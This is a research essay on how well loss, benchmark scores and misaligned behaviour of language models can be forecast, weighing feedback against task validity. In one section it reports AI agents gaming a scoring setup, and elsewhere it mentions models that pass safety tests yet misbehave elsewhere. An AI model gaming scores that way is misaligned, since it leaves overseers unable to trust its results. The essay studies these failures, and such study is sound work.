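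Many behaviours also lack a convenient target sentence. An agent can break into a website in many ways, and Xun and colleagues note that such behaviour can usually be measured only as a yes or no. Researchers can design a graded signal, such as a rating of how close the agent came, but they must design one for each behaviour. Repeated sampling avoids this problem but can require a very large number of responses. In PosteriorBench's 21 tasks, low-compute methods of producing realistic examples of a rare behaviour stopped improving after about 100,000 responses, and fine-tuning on genuine examples needed about a million to match them. Those tasks also involved only behaviours that a simple text search could detect.

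### Better scores on a stand-in

Multiple-choice answers are a stand-in for what a model does in a real conversation. Chen and colleagues tested the difference by using their forecasts to clean training data. They took 1,000 conversations from UltraChat, a public collection that had passed OpenAI's filter, and had a language model remove examples that the forecasts suggested were harmful, leaving 756. They then fine-tuned models on the cleaned data and measured how much more often the models chose misaligned options than before fine-tuning. For comparison, they also removed 244 conversations at random.

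| Model | Increase with all the data | After forecast-based filtering | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.05 points | 0.92 | 4.08 |
| Nemotron-3-Super-120B | 1.30 points | 1.04 | 1.71 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.28 points | 1.17 | 0.73 |

Filtering reduced the increase in all three models, but for GPT-4.1 random removal worked better, and Chen and colleagues could not explain why.

They then used Petri, a tool in which one language model tries to draw out bad behaviour from another over long conversations. A judge model rates how concerning the result is from 1 to 10. Across 1,500 conversations with each version of GPT-4.1, fine-tuning on all the data raised the average rating by 0.13, and fine-tuning on the filtered data raised it by 0.09. The gap of 0.04 was indistinguishable from zero. In shorter conversations, the version fine-tuned on filtered data did no better than the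 one fine-tuned on all the data.

This is weaker evidence against the forecasts than it may seem. UltraChat is fairly clean, so filtering had little to remove, and a real benefit could easily have been too small to detect. Chen and colleagues also trained the forecaster to judge whole datasets but used it to help judge single examples. Still, the result means an AUROC of 0.80 on multiple-choice questions is not yet evidence that anyone can forecast a model's behaviour in conversation.

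### Researchers who get a score after every attempt

In a second study led by Chen, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), the researcher received quick feedback instead of the forecaster. AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to train small models out of ten kinds of failure, including deception, flattery and revealing private information. An agent proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour and received a score, then repeated this for up to 48 hours.

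For each failure, Chen, Wen and Kirchner scored methods on three to five benchmarks. They calculated the fraction of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score that the method closed on each benchmark, then took the geometric mean of these fractions. A method that closed 40 per cent of the gap on two benchmarks and 10 per cent on a third would score (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.1)^(1/3), or 25 per cent. One that left the third unchanged would score zero, so the agents could not succeed by doing very well on a single test.

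For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each spent up to eight hours developing an idea for one of seven of these failures. They could not test their ideas first. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On three of the seven, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's other abilities.

The comparison is unfair to the researchers, as Chen, Wen and Kirchner acknowledge. The agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which would have looked good by luck, while the humans had one attempt each. This difference is informative, because people with relevant publications could not reliably tell in advance what would work, but agents that received a score after each attempt found something that did. The agents did no better when they started from a human idea than when they chose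 their own direction. The experts' first guesses apparently added little once feedback was available, though researchers who could run their own experiments might have improved just as quickly.

The agents' gains also carried over to tests they had not optimised for. The top method for each of the ten failures beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents never saw. Under Petri, the chosen methods reduced the target behaviour in almost every comparison, and Petri results improved as benchmark scores rose. When the agents had only one benchmark to improve, the gains did not generalise. Dense feedback can therefore teach something broader than the proxy being measured, but it may need to come from several different proxies.

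Chen, Wen and Kirchner found that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, trying to improve the score without improving the model. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier result, and in 10 it built training data that imitated a benchmark's format. None of the 39 attempts produced a method that the study reported as its best.

In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 for about 60 hours and raised its Petri score to 65 per cent, close to the released model's 72 per cent. This time Sonnet 5 was optimising for the Petri score, so Petri could not serve as an independent check. Petri is also a proxy, since one language model plays the user and another does the grading.

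Chen, Wen and Kirchner chose failures that researchers already knew how to measure. They warn that there is no benchmark for an agent to improve on when failures are new or very rare, and that other failures may appear only after days of work, so each attempt would take far longer to score. Alignment could then improve more slowly than capabilities, for which feedback is easier to get. One remedy they propose is to train a forecaster on past generations of models, using what was known about each generation to predict the failures of the next. The forecaster would learn from the outcomes that matter most, but a laboratory that produces only a few generations in several years would give it very few examples.

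## Whether feedback explains the whole difference in predictability

The evidence so far suggests an argument that a shortage of feedback is to blame for poor forecasts of behaviour. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Feedback is densest for loss, thinner for capabilities and thinnest for behaviour.
2. Forecasters become skilled to the extent that they get feedback.
3. Forecasts are most accurate for loss, less accurate for capabilities and least accurate for behaviour.
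4. Therefore, differences in feedback explain the fall in accuracy.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't strictly follow, because another factor might decrease across the three targets in the same order as feedback. Feedback explains the whole difference only if forecasters would predict all three targets equally well given equally dense feedback on each.

### How well the premises hold

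The claim about feedback density is right for typical cases. A researcher can see about 190 final losses a day from tiny models, but could wait years to see a failure that happens once in a million conversations. But a laboratory trains a flagship model about once a generation, so its loss provides very little feedback, while a researcher can measure in an afternoon how often a chatbot flatters its users. Outcomes also count as feedback only if someone predicted them, so the claim describes the feedback available to researchers, who may use much less of it.

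The claim that skill follows feedback is well supported for language models, which forecast experiments much better once they had learned from earlier results, but less so for people. Karelaia and Hogarth found no evidence that people learn well from being shown only the right answers. Kahneman and Klein mention baseball scouts, who had ample opportunity to learn which players would succeed, yet often overlooked important variables and gave too much weight to a player's appearance. Kahneman and Klein make a weaker claim themselves. They expect people with enough talent to become skilled eventually if they get good feedback and the environment provides valid cues. Anyone who argues that feedback explains the whole difference in predictability must therefore also show that benchmarks and behaviour provide valid cues.

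The claim about accuracy is hard to check because researchers measure accuracy in different units for different targets. One rough common measure is how often a forecaster ranks two cases correctly. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network to predict how a language model's benchmark scores will change during training, and tested whether it could predict which of two training configurations would end with the higher score. The table compares their result with three from earlier sections.

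| What the forecaster compared | Forecaster | Ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Final loss of two runs, one with changed code | GPT-5.6 Sol | 36 of 36 pairs |
| Final benchmark scores of two training configurations | Network trained on past runs | 77% |
| Benchmark results of two research methods | Fine-tuned GPT-4.1 | 77% |
| Whether fine-tuning would cause a particular failure | Formula fitted to past outcomes | 80% |

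Accuracy is lower for capabilities than for loss, but no lower for behaviour than for capabilities. The comparison is loose because some pairs were probably much easier than others. The failures in the last row were also fairly common and came from multiple-choice tests, so we can infer little from them about rare behaviour in public use. Still, the result suggests that behaviour need not be harder to forecast than capabilities when the forecaster has past outcomes for both.

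There is less evidence about experts' own forecasts. They have predicted benchmark scores with mixed success, and they found the effects of training on insecure code highly unexpected. OpenAI did not publish what its staff would have guessed about GPT-4's loss without a formula. None of these studies asked the same people to forecast loss, capabilities and behaviour for the same models. The third premise is therefore plausible, but nobody has tested it directly.

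### A formula has no intuition to train

The main objection to explaining the whole difference by feedback is that fitted formulas also predict benchmark scores less well than loss. Hoffmann's formula accounts for 99.5 per cent of the variation in loss in one large collection of runs, whereas a simple curve linking loss to scores worked for only 18 of 46 benchmark tasks. Fatigue, forgetting and overconfidence affect people's forecasts but not a formula's. If benchmark forecasts were worse only because people's intuition lacked practice, formulas should predict loss and benchmark scores equally well.

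A defender of the argument can reply that formulas also depend on feedback. Researchers estimate a formula's constants from finished runs, and if they have only a few noisy results, the constants will be wrong. A nurse who has seen only three infections will give the signs the wrong weights for the same reason. Sparse or noisy feedback could therefore make both people and formulas worse at forecasting.

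If this reply is right, a method with many past scores should predict new scores well. Hu and colleagues' experiment tests this. They used 144 training runs, covering six model sizes and 24 collections of text, with scores on 66 tasks, which gave 9,504 curves. The network predicted the scores for the rest of a new run from its first 20 per cent, with an average error of 1.99 percentage points. Hu and colleagues also fitted an S-shaped curve to each task to convert average loss into a score. The curve's average error was 3.56 points, even though they gave it the true loss at every later point in the run, which a real forecaster would not know.

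Benchmark scores are more predictable than simple formulas suggest. But extra outcomes do not fully explain the improvement, because the S-shaped curves were fitted to the same 144 runs as the network. The network could learn many shapes of curve, including scores that level off or fall, and it was also given the early scores of the run it was predicting. Hu and colleagues attribute about 90 per cent of the improvement to these two advantages together, and the other 10 per cent to the losses on individual tokens. More flexible methods need more outcomes, but dense feedback helps little unless the method can use it.

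The results for individual tasks are a better test of the conclusion, because the network learned from the same 144 runs for every task. The table compares the network's average error with the error of always guessing a task's average score in past runs.

| Task | Guessing the past average | S-shaped curve | Network | Error removed by the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible ending) | 6.6 points | 4.0 | 0.5 | 92% |
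| ARC-Easy (simple science questions) | 7.9 points | 5.0 | 1.9 | 76% |
| WinoGrande (working out what a word refers to) | 3.5 points | 1.7 | 1.5 | 58% |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 7.0 points | 6.5 | 5.3 | 25% |

The number of outcomes cannot explain why the network did so much better on HellaSwag than on BoolQ, but their quality might explain some of the difference. The 144 runs came from a collection that Lourie and colleagues examined in their 2025 paper. They found that its models covered too narrow a range of losses to show a trend on BoolQ, so the network may have learned very little from its BoolQ scores, even though it had plenty of them.

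The reply also doesn't explain why some formulas need so few outcomes. By the standard calculation, detecting a correlation of 0.3 takes about 85 cases and detecting one of 0.99 takes only about 4, although fitting a curve well enough to extrapolate takes more than 4. OpenAI could forecast GPT-4's loss from much smaller runs because the relation between compute and loss is so regular. How many outcomes a formula needs depends on the validity of the environment. The reply therefore shows that feedback matters, but not that equal feedback would make the three targets equally predictable.

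### Averages and thresholds

One rival explanation is that loss averages millions of small errors, while a test answer or an action can depend on a threshold. Suppose three models answer the same multiple-choice question, and each chooses the option to which it assigns the highest probability.

| Model | Probability of the correct answer | Probability of the most tempting wrong answer | Loss on the correct answer | Score |
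|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.30 | 0.42 | 1.20 | 0 |
| Medium | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.92 | 0 |
| Large | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.80 | 1 |

The loss falls steadily while the score jumps from 0 to 1. Suppose chance details of training move the loss on each token up or down by 0.1 nats. If these shifts are independent, they will change the average over a million tokens by only about 0.1/√1,000,000, or 0.0001 nats. But a shift of 0.1 nats on one token could raise the medium model's probability of the correct answer from 0.40 to 0.44, enough to change its score. Similarly, a slightly stronger tendency to send a threatening email may be enough to make an agent send it.

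If this explanation is right, predictability should fall when researchers score the same answers differently, even though they have the same amount of feedback. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues tested this with five families of models, most of them very small by current standards, and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. For each question, they calculated the correlation between a model's training compute and its result.

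On ARC-Challenge, about 90 per cent of questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the result was the logarithm of the probability of the correct answer. The share fell to 40 per cent when Schaeffer and colleagues compared that probability with those of the wrong options. Marking the answers simply as right or wrong weakened the correlations further, and other benchmarks showed a similar pattern. The models and questions were the same each time, so a shortage of feedback cannot have caused the weaker correlations.

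The wrong options matter because a model's probability of the correct answer does not determine its score. A model that gives the correct answer a probability of 0.4 answers correctly if the rest is divided equally among three wrong answers, which get 0.2 each, but incorrectly if a single wrong answer gets the remaining 0.6. Its loss on the correct answer is the same in both cases.

These results also show that averaging only partly explains the difference. The loss on a single question followed compute fairly well, with a correlation of 0.75, without averaging over millions of tokens. Averaging probably helps too, since the correlation for average loss is more than 0.99, but much of the difficulty comes from the comparison with wrong answers and from the threshold.

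Schaeffer and colleagues argue that changes in the probabilities of wrong answers do not "average out" over a whole benchmark. Chance shifts that are independent from one question to the next would largely cancel, so the claim is too strong if it means that a long benchmark would be no more regular than a single question. But a forecaster who knew only the average loss on the correct answers could not calculate the average score, because she would not know how many wrong answers were close to becoming more probable than the correct ones.

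### Vague targets and changing models

People may forecast honesty badly because they don't agree on what it is. If so, forecasts should become accurate once researchers define the outcome exactly, even if forecasters see no more outcomes than before. The fine-tuning questions that Chen and colleagues wrote specify the model, the training data, the failure and the size of increase that counts. Leading language models still ranked cases only slightly better than chance, and improved when they received past results. This is one of the clearer results in favour of feedback, because an exact definition was not enough. Vague definitions still matter in other cases. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR counted cheating, and nobody can score a forecast until someone chooses a rule for counting it.

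**Distance from the training objective.** Pretraining directly lowers the loss, while benchmark scores and honesty change as side effects. If this explains the gradient, anything that training directly improves should be easy to forecast, and side effects should be hard. Neither prediction fits the evidence well. Reinforcement learning directly raises a model's reward, but Zhao and colleagues found reward curves much harder to predict than pretraining loss, with best skill scores of 0.43 and 0.70. The toxicity of a model's text is a side effect of pretraining, but Ganguli and colleagues found that it rose smoothly with model size. Rewards are also noisier than loss, so the comparison isn't decisive, but being close to the training objective is not enough to make something predictable.

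**Changes between generations.** A forecaster may learn a real pattern from one generation of models that no longer holds for the next. In that case her errors should jump when developers change their methods, even though she has as many past outcomes as before. Hu and colleagues found such a jump when they tested the S-shaped curves on new runs of familiar models and on two unfamiliar families, which had different training text and sizes and included a model with a different architecture. The curves' errors were about four times as large on the unfamiliar families, even though the curves were again given the true loss. The network's errors remained lower than the curves' on these families, so some patterns carried over.

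This could help explain the order of the three targets. Pretraining loss is settled before the later stages of training begin, so changes to those stages cannot affect it. A model's behaviour depends on pretraining and everything that follows, so developers can make old lessons obsolete in many more ways. Changes between generations also reduce useful feedback. If only the last two generations resemble the next one, a researcher who remembers six has fewer relevant outcomes to learn from than she thinks.

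The physician who spread typhoid made his own predictions come true, but a warning about a language model can lead developers to prevent the failure it predicts. If this is why forecasts of behaviour look bad, most of the errors should be overestimates of failures that developers acted on. Forecasters should not overestimate failures that nobody tried to fix. A lack of practice alone would not produce this pattern.

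Chen and colleagues' method for cleaning training data shows how this could happen. In each round, their system forecasts the risk of each failure, and a language model removes examples that appear to cause the failures the system flagged. The process stops when no failure's forecast risk is higher than it would be for sound data. If the cleaning worked perfectly, none of the flagged failures would occur, so every warning would look like a false alarm.

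Developers can also change a run when they expect a disappointing loss, but the formula remains useful because they can enter the new model size and amount of text. A repair to behaviour is harder to account for in a forecast. Chen and colleagues note that repeated safety training can fit a model too closely to the tests that revealed its failures. The model could then pass the next test despite a warning that it would fail, yet still behave elsewhere as the warning predicted. To test whether feedback explains the difference in predictability, researchers would have to score forecasts separately for failures that developers tried to fix and for those they left alone.

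### Where feedback and validity come apart

Feedback and validity are both lower for rare misbehaviour than for the loss of small models, so comparing the two cases can't show whether feedback or validity matters more. Cases in which only one of them is low are more useful.

| | Dense feedback | Thin feedback |
|---|---|---|
| **High validity** | **Loss of well-tuned small models.** Researchers can see many outcomes a day, and formulas forecast new ones accurately. | **Loss of a single frontier run.** A laboratory sees about one outcome per generation, but a formula fitted to smaller runs can forecast it. |
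| **Low or unknown validity** | **Benchmark tasks without a trend.** Researchers have tested many models and snapshots, but simple formulas still forecast scores badly. | **Rare behaviour in new settings.** Researchers see few or no outcomes and do not know which cues matter. |

If only feedback mattered, forecasts would be good in the left-hand column and poor in the right-hand one, whereas if only validity mattered, they would be good in the top row and poor in the bottom one. The frontier run and the trendless benchmarks distinguish these possibilities, and both favour validity.

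Neither case is entirely clear. OpenAI had only one GPT-4, but it got feedback from many smaller runs that followed the same rule. And some benchmark tasks may be in the wrong row, as BoolQ probably was until researchers looked at models with a wider range of losses.

Rare behaviour is the hardest case to interpret. Kahneman and Klein mention research showing that weather forecasters predict everyday temperature and rainfall better than hail. They may have seen too few hailstorms to learn the signs, or the signs may be poor, and their record does not show which. The same is true of a researcher who fails to foresee that an agent will attack a real website. When Jones and colleagues measured the probability of rare responses instead of waiting for them to occur, they could often forecast the risk to within a factor of ten. So some rare behaviour probably belongs in the top row.

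### Which term of the lens equation falls

The lens model equation can express the same argument in numbers. When C is zero, a forecaster's accuracy is G × R_e × R_s. R_e is the predictability of the task, G is how well she weights the cues, and R_s is how consistently she applies those weights. The values below are illustrative because nobody has measured them for these three targets. The column for behaviour assumes she knows what kind of situation the model will face.

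| | Loss | Capabilities | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictability, R_e | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Matching, G | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.40 |
| Consistency, R_s | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Accuracy | 0.88 | 0.51 | 0.17 |
| Accuracy if G and R_s stayed at 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Accuracy if R_e stayed at 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.27 |

From loss to capabilities, R_e falls more than any other term. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the way answers are marked weakens their relation to compute, and Hu and colleagues' network predicted some tasks much better than others from the same runs. From capabilities to behaviour, G falls the most. Researchers have seen few outcomes from which they could learn how much weight to give each feature of a situation or dataset, and forecasts of fine-tuning improved a great deal when they came from a formula with weights fitted to past results.

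If these values were roughly right, feedback would explain most of the second fall but much less of the first. Giving the forecaster the same G and R_s for every target would raise her accuracy on behaviour from 0.17 to 0.54, still well below her 0.88 on loss. Making all three targets equally predictable instead would raise it only to 0.27. Feedback doesn't explain a fixed percentage of the fall, because the terms multiply and the effect of improving one depends on how high the others already are.

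The calculation leaves out anything the forecaster knows beyond the listed cues. The last part of the equation, C√(1 − R_e²)√(1 − R_s²), allows for this. Suppose C is 0.3 for both loss and behaviour. Her accuracy on loss would rise by only 0.02, because the listed cues leave almost nothing to explain. Her accuracy on behaviour would rise by 0.17, doubling it. A researcher's unexplained hunches could therefore add most where formulas are weakest. But this follows only from the equation. No record of predictions shows whether researchers have such knowledge about behaviour, and a C of zero is just as possible.

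### Validity that only dense feedback reveals

The table treats feedback and validity as independent, but researchers may need a lot of feedback to discover that a task is predictable. Lourie and colleagues (2026) could see the scaling law in small models only after trying dozens of configurations at each size. A researcher who stopped at 16 configurations per size would have put the loss of small models in the table's bottom row.

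How much searching it takes depends on how many settings matter. Lourie and colleagues expect the gap between the best loss found in M random tries and the best possible loss to shrink in proportion to

M^(−2/γ),

where γ is the effective number of settings, meaning the number that still make a real difference close to the best configuration. If only one setting matters, about three times as many tries reduce the gap tenfold. If four matter, it takes 100 times as many. They found that γ falls towards one as models grow, so the pattern is hardest to find in the models that need the least compute.

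A regular pattern can stay hidden for years, as happened with the placement of normalisation layers. Researchers introduced the post-norm arrangement in 2017, and took nearly three years and a theoretical analysis to settle on pre-norm. Lourie and colleagues reached the same answer with about 1,500 training runs on models of at most 134 million parameters, using about as much compute in total as five runs of a billion-parameter model. They already knew which answer the field had chosen, and they needed judgement to interpret the curves, so this was not a forecast. But their result suggests that useful evidence was available in small models long before anyone searched them thoroughly enough to find it.

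This complicates the argument that feedback doesn't explain the whole difference. If researchers estimate R_e from a few badly chosen outcomes, they will often underestimate it and mistake a difference in feedback for a difference in validity. That may have happened with BoolQ and with emergent misalignment, which surprised experts but which Turner and colleagues could produce reliably within months. The R_e of 0.60 for behaviour in the table of illustrative values could be too low for the same reason.

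Researchers can sometimes check whether they have searched enough settings. Lourie and colleagues found that when a random search gets close to the best settings, its best results follow a known statistical distribution. If the results don't follow that distribution, the search has probably missed the best settings, and failing to find a scaling law is weak evidence that none exists. The evaluations of rare behaviour described earlier had no comparable check. After a thousand conversations without a failure, researchers cannot tell whether misbehaviour has no usable warning signs or whether they have yet to test the situations in which those signs appear.

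However, more feedback will not always reveal a pattern, as stock pickers show. Writing about political forecasting, Kahneman and Klein ask readers to imagine that Hitler, Stalin and Mao had each been conceived as a girl. History would have gone differently, but nobody can work out how. Some of a model's actions may depend on causes just as small and hard to observe.

Someone who believes that feedback explains the whole difference could always answer a failed forecast by asking for more outcomes. To make that belief testable, she would have to say beforehand how many outcomes should be enough, and from how wide a range of models and situations. If a flexible forecaster had those outcomes and still predicted behaviour much less accurately than it predicted loss, something other than feedback would have to explain the rest of the difference.
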